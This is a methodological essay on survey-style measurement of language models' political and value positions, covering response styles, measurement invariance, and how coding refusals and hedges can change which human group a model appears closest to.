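NCME's *Item Response Tree IRTree Models Slides* (2025), from a US professional body for educational measurement, show a tree with an extra first choice between answering and not answering, so refusals can be coded without placing them on the scale. Balanced items are still necessary because the tree does not remove acquiescence: a habit of agreeing raises $p_{\text{agree}}$ just as an opinion does. The tree may also discard some opinion along with the response style, since people who care about rents have a good reason to answer "strongly".

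### Anchoring vignettes

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) describes a standard account in which people answer a survey question by understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and mapping that judgment onto the scale. Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), correct the mapping. Each respondent rates themselves and the same short descriptions of fictional people, and the analyst compares the ratings.

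Suppose Ana wants no limits on rents, Ben wants rents to rise no faster than wages, and Cara wants a ten-year freeze. A person and a model rate how strongly each of them supports rent control, from 1 to 5:

| Respondent | Ana | Ben | Cara | Own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The person and the model both gave themselves a 4, but the person ranks between Ben and Cara, while the model ties with Cara. The analyst can record this on a new scale from 1 (below Ana) to 7 (above Cara), with even numbers for ties. The person scores 5 and the model 6.

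The method assumes that respondents understand the vignettes in the same way and rate themselves by the same standard they apply to the fictional people. The second assumption is doubtful for a model trained to stay neutral on politics. Such a model may call Cara a strong supporter and still rate itself 3.

### The argument for correcting a model's answers

The case for applying these methods to a model can be set out as follows:

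- **P1:** The model's response style is stable across topics.
- **P2:** The style can be separated from the content of the items.
- **P3:** There are enough respondents from whom to estimate it.
- **P4:** The style and the items mean the same in models and in people.
- **P5:** The style does not change with the prompt.
- **Conclusion:** The corrected score puts the model on the same scale as the human groups.

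Not every method depends on every premise. For example, standardising and vignettes need only the respondent's own answers, so P3 matters mainly for the regression and the tree.

### P1: stability across topics

Meyer and colleagues found that a model's tendency to favour one end of the scale was stable in direction and size, most of all within one questionnaire or type of instrument and less so between self-reports and behavioural tasks. The average size of the bias was 0.30 on personality instruments and 0.51 on risk instruments. A correction based on the personality average would therefore leave about two fifths of the average bias on risk instruments, even if both biases went in the same direction. Neither set covers political opinions, so it would be safer to estimate the bias in political answers from other political items than from personality tests.

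P1 is false for refusals almost by design, because developers can train a model to avoid particular topics. In Timoneda's conversations, Gemma refused every question about abortion but answered nearly every question about climate change unless the user was sceptical. A refusal rate estimated from the climate questions would have been almost useless for predicting refusals on abortion.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, show how much training can change refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3.2 model further on liberal or conservative texts, then collected open-ended replies to 105 political statements. Another model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer":

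| Model | Original | Trained on liberal texts | Trained on conservative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

The percentages are the shares of "prefer not to answer" responses. Wachter and colleagues analysed these responses separately from the direction of the remaining answers, much as a tree with a refusal branch does. This keeps avoidance out of the opinion score, but it can't show which side a model would have taken on the questions it avoided.

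### P2: separating style from content

With balanced items, the separation is partly possible. Meyer and colleagues calculated the share of variation that comes from bias with a formula that assumes trait and bias are independent:

$$\pi_b=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between respondents' average ratings on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The neuroticism correlations given earlier imply bias shares of 84% for models ($\rho$ = +0.68) and 9% for people ($\rho$ = −0.82).

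This only isolates response habits that don't depend on content. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found one that does. They gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires and searched for shared patterns. One dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models in questionnaire scores. Because the questionnaires cover so many subjects, that dimension looks like a response style.

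But the dimension was related to what the items said. Three raters who had not seen the models' answers judged 300 items. Models high on the dimension tended to agree more with items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less with socially desirable ones. The ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension. Still, an agreement score computed from items like "I often feel anxious" would partly measure whether a model claims to have feelings, so subtracting it from the model's views on rent control would not be a valid correction.

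Social desirability poses a similar problem because balanced items don't correct for it. A model that agrees with every admirable statement will reject the reversed version, so its habit is mistaken for a real trait or opinion.

### P3: who counts as a respondent

A thousand runs of one model are not equivalent to a thousand human respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeats are identical, to measure how similar their models' 20 repeated runs were. The median was 0.87, above the published figure of 0.78 for people who take a questionnaire twice.

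Runs this similar add little information. If $n$ runs correlate at $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent respondents for estimating an average. Wachter and colleagues collected 105 responses from each of six models and counted them as a sample of 630, to satisfy a rule of thumb that a sample should be at least five times the number of items. If runs of one model correlated at 0.87, the 630 would be worth about seven respondents. The six models also come from only two original ones.

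If researchers put each item to the model in a fresh conversation and then combine the 17th answer to every item into "respondent 17", the answers in that row have no more in common than any others from that model. Any pattern that an item response model finds across such rows has to come from differences between models.

Meyer and colleagues and Plisiecki and colleagues restored variation by using many models as respondents. But models differ simultaneously in training, in what their developers allow them to say and in how they use a scale. On Plisiecki and colleagues' main dimension, scores ran from −10.34 for GPT-5.4-Pro to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gap between those two models comes from response style and how much from policy. Fifty or so models is also a small sample compared with the 12,506 people in the study of extreme responding.

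An analyst could avoid the shortage by estimating the item properties from people's answers and using the model's answers only to estimate the model's position. The correction would then depend entirely on P4.

### P4: measurement invariance between models and people

Measurement invariance means that an item is related to the underlying opinion or trait in the same way in two groups. A common way to write the relation is

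$$x_{ij}=\tau_j+\lambda_j\theta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The intercept $\tau_j$ is the rating of someone whose position $\theta_i$ is zero, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the rating rises with that position. According to *Position* (2025), researchers estimate both values separately for models and people, and reject strong invariance if the two sets of estimates differ significantly. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

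Suppose the loading is 1 for both groups, but the intercept is 3 for people and 3.5 for models. A rating of 4 then means a position of 1 for a person and 0.5 for a model. Researchers can still meaningfully compare models with one another, but not directly with a human group.

The available evidence mostly goes against invariance:

- The early personality study that measured agreement in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 also tested whether the models' answers had the human five-factor structure. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), they did not, and the human model fitted far below acceptable levels even when internal consistency looked good.
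- In Meyer and colleagues' data, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages was negative among people and positive among models on all five traits, not just neuroticism.
- Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the factor structure of a work-engagement scale in people and in 37 models. For 10 models, the match was no better than could arise from shuffling the items. They also attempted a formal invariance check but left it out of their scores, because the statistical models did not converge reliably.

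A test between two simulated groups cannot fill this gap, because even a perfect result would show only that one model simulates both groups in the same way. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared simulated men and women and found support for equal loadings. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, from 0.953 to 0.932.

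Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, an undated preliminary draft, put models and people into one item response model. They gave 260 World Values Survey items to four models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 300 times per item and language, and added about 6,800 human respondents. Their one-dimensional version has the form

$$\Pr(y_{ij}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_{jk})}}$$

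where $a_j$ is how sharply an item separates respondents and $b_{jk}$ is the threshold for giving answer $k$ or higher. For the comparison with people, they added a second dimension to absorb systematic differences between people and models. People were clearly separated from all four models on both dimensions and in every language.

The gap between the model and human respondents may reflect different opinions, but placing both on a common scale cannot show that it does. The scale applies the same thresholds to every respondent, so if a model needs a stronger opinion than a person does to choose "strongly agree", that difference changes the model's estimated position. The second dimension may capture some of this difference in response style, but it could just as well capture real disagreement.

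Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026) notes that Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of emancipative values, rejects the requirement, and that the index itself fails it across countries. Only its component on pro-choice attitudes was equivalent. Their objection is a good reason not to dismiss a comparison over a slightly different loading, but it is a weaker defence when the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items has the opposite sign.

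### P5: changes with the prompt

Meyer and colleagues repeated their analysis under ten conditions, varying whether the model saw earlier items, how they extracted the answer and the order of the options. In all ten, the apparent consistency of the models' answers fell steeply as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. So the models as a group remained biased in every condition, though an individual model's bias may have changed between conditions.

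Other changes do move individual answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė translated their Lithuanian questionnaire and profiles into English, ratings of the same item by the same simulated employee changed by 0.26 points on average. Han and Liu found larger differences between languages than between models. The instruction to use the extremes, described earlier, also widened the spread of answers.

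People's response styles also vary. *Response Styles and how to Correct them* reports differences between paper, telephone and online versions of the same questionnaire. Researchers often can't repeat a whole survey in another format with people, but they can with a model, so they have little reason to estimate its style in one language, prompt or answer format and apply the correction in another.

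### Recovering a known position

A correction may still be useful when some premises fail, provided that it returns positions the analyst already knows. To check this, the analyst instructs the model to hold a stated view and then administers the items:

1. Write several views on rent control, from firm opposition to firm support, without copying the wording of the items.
2. Have people who hold each view answer the items. Their average is the target on the human scale.
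3. Give the model each view and the same items, in the prompt format of the main study.
4. Correct its answers with a style estimate from other items.
5. Compare the errors before and after the correction.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, ran a similar check for personality. They wrote 50 personas with known scores on five traits and gave them to nine models. The personas supply real variation, which repeated runs of one prompt lack. The models either rated 60 statements one by one or compared them in 30 pairs roughly matched for desirability. Okada and colleagues scored both formats with item response models.

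They also told the models to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. With single ratings, the second instruction significantly shifted all 45 combinations of model and trait towards the desirable answer, but with pairs it significantly shifted only four. Under honest instructions, the single ratings often tracked the personas' true scores more closely, though most correlations for the pairs were still at least 0.50. The comparison somewhat favours single ratings because they gave 60 answers per persona, while the pairs gave 30.

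A correlation is not enough for comparing a model with human groups, because it ignores errors in level and spread. Suppose a model shrinks every answer's distance from the midpoint to 66%, but the analyst estimates 80% from unrelated items and corrects by that amount:

| Instructed position | Recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4.0 | 3.66 | 3.83 |

Both the recorded and the corrected scores correlate perfectly with the instructed positions, so only their distances from those positions show that the correction roughly halves the error at 2.0 and 4.0. The correction is worth using even though its estimate of the response style is wrong.

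Wachter and colleagues further trained models to be liberal or conservative, which provides another kind of known position. The left-right score separated the liberal and conservative versions and placed the original models between them. This is encouraging, but it is not an independent test because the same models were also used to calibrate the scale. The original GPT-3.5's place in the middle is based on the roughly 7% of replies in which it took a stance.

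Recovering an instructed position also does not prove that the correction works on the model's default answers. The model may choose end points more often when told to play a committed supporter than it does by default. The analyst can check for this by comparing end-point use and the balanced-item estimate of acquiescence with and without the instruction. If they differ much, the check has validated the correction only for a response style that the model does not normally use. Refusals need separate treatment, because a model told to hold a view may answer questions it would otherwise decline.

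## How coding rules change which human group a model is closest to

Take a political scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) on which three human groups average 2, 3 and 4. A model receives ten items. It takes a position on four of them, with an average of 2, refuses four and hedges on two. The group it appears closest to depends on what the analyst does with the other six replies:

| Rule | Calculation | Position | Closest group |
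|---|---|---|---|
| Omit refusals and hedges | 8/4 | 2.0 | Left |
| Omit refusals, score hedges at 3 | (8 + 6)/6 | 2.33 | Left |
| Score refusals and hedges at 3 | (8 + 18)/10 | 2.6 | Centre |
| Score refusals and hedges at 1 | (8 + 6)/10 | 1.4 | Left |
| Score refusals and hedges at 5 | (8 + 30)/10 | 3.8 | Right |

The last two rows give the worst-case bounds, and within that range the model could be closest to any of the three groups. An analyst who is confident that hedges should be coded as 3 can apply the bounds to the refusals alone. This narrows the range to 1.8 to 3.4, which rules out the right group but not the other two.

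The same rules hardly change the human groups' averages. Suppose 5% of the left group's answers are missing and the rest average 2. Scoring the missing answers at 3 raises the group's average to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05, while the model's average rises from 2.0 to 2.6. The analyst has applied the same rule to both, but the model's average has risen twelve times as much as the group's.

A full point is also a generous gap to assume between the groups. If the second group averaged 2.2 instead of 3, scoring one non-answer in ten at 3 would put the model at 2.1, halfway between the two groups. The comparison also assumes that the model's four positions are accurate, although acquiescence or compression may have shifted them too.

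### How little separates real groups

The gaps between groups in OpinionQA's alignment scores can be small. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 had an alignment of 0.718 with Democrats and 0.679 with Republicans, a gap of 0.039. For the base model davinci, the scores were 0.781 and 0.769, a gap of 0.012. The model with the clearer lean toward a group may not be the model closest to that group. Text-davinci-003 had the clearer Democratic lean, but davinci was closer to Democrats.

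The gaps are small partly because the human groups resemble one another. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a model $M$ can't be much closer to one group than to another if the two groups are close together:

$$\left|A(M,G_1)-A(M,G_2)\right|\le 1-A(G_1,G_2)$$

If two groups have an alignment of 0.96 with each other, a model's scores with them can differ by at most 0.04. This is true whether the model has strong partisan views or answers at random.

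The table below uses the scores for the five ideological groups. The lead is the difference between a model's highest and second-highest score, and the last column repeats the refusal rates from the same paper.

| Model | Closest group | Second closest | Lead | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | Moderate | Very conservative | 0.005 | 21.2% |
| j1-jumbo | Moderate | Very conservative | 0.017 | 13.2% |
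| j1-grande-v2-beta | Moderate | Liberal | 0.016 | 13.1% |
| ada | Moderate | Very conservative | 0.011 | 17.1% |
| davinci | Moderate | Liberal | 0.018 | 13.7% |
| text-ada-001 | Conservative | Moderate | 0.001 | 16.4% |
| text-davinci-001 | Moderate | Liberal | 0.001 | 1.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | Liberal | Moderate | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | Liberal | Very liberal | 0.010 | 2.0% |

Placing the refusals on the scale could change a score by at most the refusal rate. The lead is smaller than the refusal rate in all nine rows, so these figures don't rule out a different closest group for any of the models. A change seems much more plausible for text-ada-001, which has a lead of 0.001 and a refusal rate of 16.4%, than for text-davinci-003, which refused only 2% of the time.

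Small gaps also occur with newer models. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election, compares six models with eight parties on 97 policy propositions, scored from −2 to +2. It found that the Social Democrats were the closest party to every model, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but for GPT the Centre Party was less than 0.001 further away. Changing a model's score on one proposition by one point can change an average distance by 1/97, or about 0.010, which is more than ten times that gap. Recoding one hedge could therefore change which party is closest to GPT, provided that the two parties disagree on the proposition.

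The study tested all 28 pairs of parties for each model and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. It concludes that the Social Democrats are numerically closest, but that there is no evidence that any model has a distinctly Social Democratic position.

### Eight questions dropped from the European Social Survey

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) show what happens when researchers omit the items that models refuse. They compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They used 47 questions about values and opinions, three of which had three versions each, for a total of 53 items.

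Each model received every question 20 times in English. The prompt asked for a whole number on the survey's scale, but replies could contain any text, and a program with fixed rules extracted the answer. Wightman and colleagues checked the program by hand on 127 replies that contained more than a number. Most of these were refusals or otherwise invalid, and the program was right on 97.6% of the 127.

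For each question, the researchers took the model's most common answer and measured how far it was from each person's answer. They then excluded the eight questions that at least one model had refused in all 20 runs, which left 45. A question needed only one valid answer from each model to be kept, so a model's "most common" answer could come from a single run.

The table compares scores on all the questions with scores on the 45 that every model answered. A score of 1 would mean the model gave the same answer as everyone in the survey.

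| Model | Refusals, all questions | Refusals, 45 questions | Score, all questions | Score, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.632 | 0.608 |
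| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.717 | 0.708 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% | 11.4% | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 9.5% | 8.9% | 0.610 | 0.581 |

Dropping the eight questions lowered most scores by 0.01 to 0.03 but barely changed those of the three Claude models. The six highest-scoring models kept their order. GPT-5.2 moved from ninth place to seventh, past both versions of Mistral Medium.

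The Claude figures are harder to interpret than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a usable answer to only 46 of the 53 questions, so its score for "all questions" presumably leaves out the other seven. If so, its two scores cover nearly the same questions, and their similarity is weak evidence of how it would have scored on the unanswered ones.

DeepSeek V4 answered all 53 questions, but its score fell by 0.024 when eight were dropped because other models had refused them. If all 53 questions counted equally, DeepSeek would have scored about 0.77 on those eight, compared with 0.61 on the rest. The dropped questions were clearly not a random selection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused seven of them every time, so DeepSeek's score depends partly on which other models the researchers included.

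### The human benchmark moves too

When an analyst drops an item, the comparison loses people's answers to it as well as the model's. In this section's opening example, the left, centre and right groups' averages of 2, 3 and 4 came from all ten items. Suppose that on the four items the model answered, the groups average 1.5, 2.2 and 3.4, because those items draw more left-wing answers from everyone. The model's average of 2.0 is then closest to the centre group, at 0.2 points away, compared with 0.5 for the left group.

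So omitting items can by itself produce either result. The model looks left-wing when compared with the groups' averages over ten items, but centrist when compared with their averages over the same four items as the model. The second comparison is sounder because it uses the same questions for the model and the groups. But it covers only those four items, and calling the model "closest to the centre" without saying so would be misleading.

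The European Social Survey questions that models refused were often ones that people skipped too. The median respondent answered all 47 questions, but 14.9% of respondents gave no answer when asked to place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13.2% gave none when asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. These were the only questions with human nonresponse of 10% or more, and both were among the eight that Wightman and colleagues excluded.

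The low average nonresponse rate for people can therefore lead readers to underestimate how much coding affects the items that matter most. If the members of a group who answer place themselves at 3 on the 0-to-10 left-right scale and 14.9% don't answer, scoring the missing answers at 5 moves the group's average to 3.30, and worst-case bounds on that average are about 1.5 points apart. At the 1.5% nonresponse rate in OpinionQA, the same scoring would move the average only to 3.03.

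Excluding the left-right question avoids that difficulty but removes the survey's most direct question about political position, so the comparison depends more on trust, climate change, gender roles and personal values. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and the rights of gay people may explain why religious respondents score lower, since most models either refuse these questions or answer in favour of equal rights. If models refuse the questions on which human groups differ most, dropping those questions will make the groups look more equally close to the model than they are.

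The study checked this by drawing new samples from each model's 20 replies, refusals included, and recalculating everything 5,000 times. The number of usable questions varied between 41 and 45, and DeepSeek V4's overall score ranged from 0.594 to 0.650, compared with 0.608 to 0.609 when only the people were resampled. But the differences between social groups, averaged over the ten models, remained stable. For instance, more educated and better-off people still had higher scores.

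The check can't show what removing the eight questions did, because they stayed out of the set throughout. It also relies on an average over ten models, which can stay the same even if one model's closest group changes. A small change to the question set is unlikely to reverse the order of Sweden and Bulgaria, the countries with the highest and lowest scores, which were 0.090 apart. But women and men were only 0.0095 apart, and for Claude Opus 4.7 their order was already reversed.

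### Midpoint scoring favours groups with mild answers

Some groups choose the ends of a scale more often than others. To see how much this affected their results, Wightman and colleagues created an artificial model that always picks the centre. It scored higher with some groups than with others only because those groups gave milder answers. The pattern did not explain the main findings, though it may have contributed to some groups' scores. Among the real models, Mistral Large clearly tended to score lower with people who gave more extreme answers.

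Scoring refusals at the midpoint mixes this artificial model into the real one. If $n$ is the share of items that a model refuses, its score with group $G$ becomes

$$(1-n)\,A_{\text{answered}}(G)+n\,A_{\text{midpoint}}(G)$$

Suppose one group chooses only "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" on a five-point scale, while another chooses only "Agree" and "Disagree". A model whose answers are all coded as 3, the midpoint, is two steps from every answer in the first group and one step from every answer in the second. Its similarity scores are therefore 1 − 2/4 = 0.50 for the first group and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for the second.

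Suppose a model's real answers score 0.80 with the first group and 0.75 with the second. If the model refuses 40% of the items and the analyst codes these refusals as 3, its score with the first group falls to 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68, while its score with the second stays at 0.75. The second group is now the closest, even though the refusals contained no information about either group. In this example, any refusal rate above one in six changes which group is closest.

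A similar problem arises in comparisons with political parties when the parties' own answers can be neutral. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes a test of Wahlweise, a chatbot that told voters where German parties stood before the 2025 election. The researchers compared the positions it gave for each party with that party's own answers in the Wahl-O-Mat. They coded a reply as neutral if it described no clear stance, cited a lack of context or refused. Overall, 46% of the replies matched the parties' answers, and the rate for individual parties ranged from 38% to 50%.

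A refusal therefore counted as correct whenever the party had chosen "neutral". As in the earlier voting-advice example, this favours parties with many neutral answers. Refusals were also uneven across subjects, because a filter blocked the statement on abortion for every party.

### A different set of items, a different closest group

Losing a few items matters more when the group a model is closest to varies by topic, as OpinionQA suggests it did for the older models. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the items into 23 topics and calculated the share of topics on which a model's closest group overall was also its closest group on that topic. Averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology, this share ranged from 39% for text-ada-001 to 62% for ada. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, whose overall scores leaned liberal, were closest to conservatives on religion.

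Suppose such a model refused most questions about religion. Omitting those questions would remove the topic on which it resembled conservatives and make it look more consistently liberal, without changing any answer it gave.

Barmettler found a comparable shift by changing the test. On Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with politicians, most models were closest to the Social Democrats and the Greens. On 48 real referendums, most agreed most often with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. Claude was the exception and stayed closest to the Green Liberals on both. The shift can't be attributed to the choice of items alone, because the tests differ in format as well as subject and some models tended to vote "no" on everything. It still shows how much a label such as "closest to the Greens" depends on the questionnaire.

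The choice of questions can change which kind of human group matters. On the 45 common questions in the European survey, a person's country explained about as much of the variation in individual scores as 15 social characteristics together, or more. On the 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition or adventure, country explained a much smaller part for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. A researcher who kept only these less controversial questions, perhaps because models answer them readily, might conclude that nationality hardly matters.

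When a model refuses most prompts, few answers remain to compare. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) reports how often Google's Gemini answered 24 prompts about each country's parties before the 2024 European elections. In the 20 countries listed, it answered 139 of 480 prompts, or 29%. It answered 17 in Cyprus, but only two each in Finland, Slovakia and Sweden, and one in Poland. If the refusals are omitted, Gemini's favourite party in Poland is based on a single reply. Current versions of Gemini may behave quite differently, but the same problem would arise with any model that answers so rarely.

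### Forty-eight specifications in GYROval

*GYROval*, a benchmark released in 2026, contains 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor one side, such as personal autonomy over obedience. The researchers gave the English scenarios to 20 models, in most cases 30 times each, and tested whether how they handled missing answers affected their conclusions.

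The main analysis excludes refusals and unreadable replies. An alternative analysis replaces each one with the most common answer to the same item. Combining this choice with others, such as whether to keep a duplicated scenario and whether to exclude scenarios with fewer than five valid runs, gave 48 specifications.

The outcome was Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings of the models agree and is 1 when they are identical. The rankings came from different conditions, such as the subject, the language and the role given to the model. Filling the gaps changed W by at most 0.0051. The other analytical choices changed it somewhat more, and for one set of rankings W varied between 0.716 and 0.741.

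This is good evidence that the benchmark's own conclusions do not depend on its missing answers, but only 2,658 of the 148,500 English replies (1.79%) were unusable. Just 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the others were blank or unreadable.

The replacement answers could hardly have made a difference. Filling the gaps changed only 1,518 replies. The remaining 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs (38 × 30 = 1,140), which suggests that each gap was filled with the model's own most common answer to that scenario. Most models gave almost the same answers in every run. If a model chooses autonomy in all 20 of its usable runs and leaves ten blank, its score is 1.0 whether the blanks are excluded or filled with its usual answer. Scoring the blanks halfway between the two options would have been a harder test, because it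 would have lowered the score to 25/30, or 0.83.

Another limitation of W is that it compares rankings from different conditions under a single rule, not rankings under different rules. If filling the gaps moved a model from fifth place to tenth in every condition, the conditions would agree as well as before and W would barely change. The change in W therefore does not measure how far individual scores or places moved.

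Finally, nobody has given these scenarios to a human sample, so the results cannot show which group a model is closest to. Two other recalculations cannot show this either, because neither measured the distance to a human group. Timoneda recomputed how far models move towards the user, and Liu and colleagues recomputed differences in refusal rates. Both found that the coding rule could change an estimate considerably.

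Scores on the benchmark also vary by topic, which is another reason to watch the mix of items. Pooled over all models, the average score was 0.549 for science scenarios and 0.756 for family scenarios. If a model refused the family scenarios, omitting the refusals would remove its highest-scoring items and lower its total by far more than any of the 48 specifications could show.

### When a model refuses some simulated people and answers for others

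Some studies ask a model to answer as a member of each human group and then check how closely the simulated group matches the real one. Omitting refusals can also distort these comparisons, because a model may refuse to answer as some people more often than as others.

*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports such a case from a survey about abortion with 627 simulated respondents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was the only one that refused. In a single run it refused about 8 to 10% of the respondents, which sounds manageable. The rates by group look very different. They count a simulated person as refused if the model failed to give a valid set of answers in at least one of three runs:

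| Simulated respondents | Refused |
|---|---|
| Race "Other" | 75.0% |
| White | 8.1% |
| Aged 15 to 18 | 60.0% |
| Aged 19 to 24 | 6.6% |
| Very religious | 42.6% |
| Somewhat religious | 7.8% |

An analyst who drops the refusals will compare real very religious people with only the simulated profiles the model answered for. If the refused profiles would have answered differently from the rest, the simulated group's position will be wrong, and by more than that of the simulated somewhat religious group. Scoring the refusals at the midpoint would not fix this, because it would pull the very religious group towards the centre several times as strongly as the somewhat religious one, and so create or hide a difference between them.

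*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that a measure of bias cannot detect unequal refusals if the analyst removes them before scoring. This is true at any refusal rate above zero, but the evidence on how often it matters is narrow. The paper's example comes from the same Llama model, and the paper cautions that other models may show smaller differences or none.

### What a reader needs in order to judge a published position

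A claim that a model is closest to Democrats, or to Swedes, or to the centre, is hard to assess without the following information:

- The refusal rate for each item. Claude Opus 4.7's overall rate of 20.8% in the European study could mean that it refused every question about a fifth of the time. In fact, it never answered five of the 53 questions and refused only 11.8% of the time on the 45 common ones. An average over all items hides which topics are missing. Where a model plays members of different groups, readers need the rate for each group too.
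- The rule for each kind of non-answer. Explicit declines, both-sides accounts, hedges, unreadable replies and blocked replies may each need a different rule. If the researchers publish the number of replies in each category, readers can recalculate the position under a rule they find more convincing.
- The treatment of the human answers. The human averages should come from the same items as the model's, and the same rule should apply to people's "don't know" and "it depends". Readers also need the human nonresponse rate for each item, because a low average can conceal items like the left-right question.
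- The results under alternative rules. The useful result to report is the closest group under each rule, with the lead over the second-closest group and its uncertainty. A statement that the scores "barely changed" is not enough when a lead is 0.001.

One more number is easy to calculate and often more informative than the worst-case bounds. It is the average that the missing answers would need for the closest group to change. In the example with ten items, the model passes the halfway point between the left and centre groups when

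$$\frac{8+6\mu}{10}=2.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu\approx2.83$$

The model is closest to the right group only if $\mu$ exceeds 4.5. It is closest to the left group if the six non-answers conceal mildly left-wing views, averaging 2.5, and to the centre group if they reflect moderate views, averaging 3.
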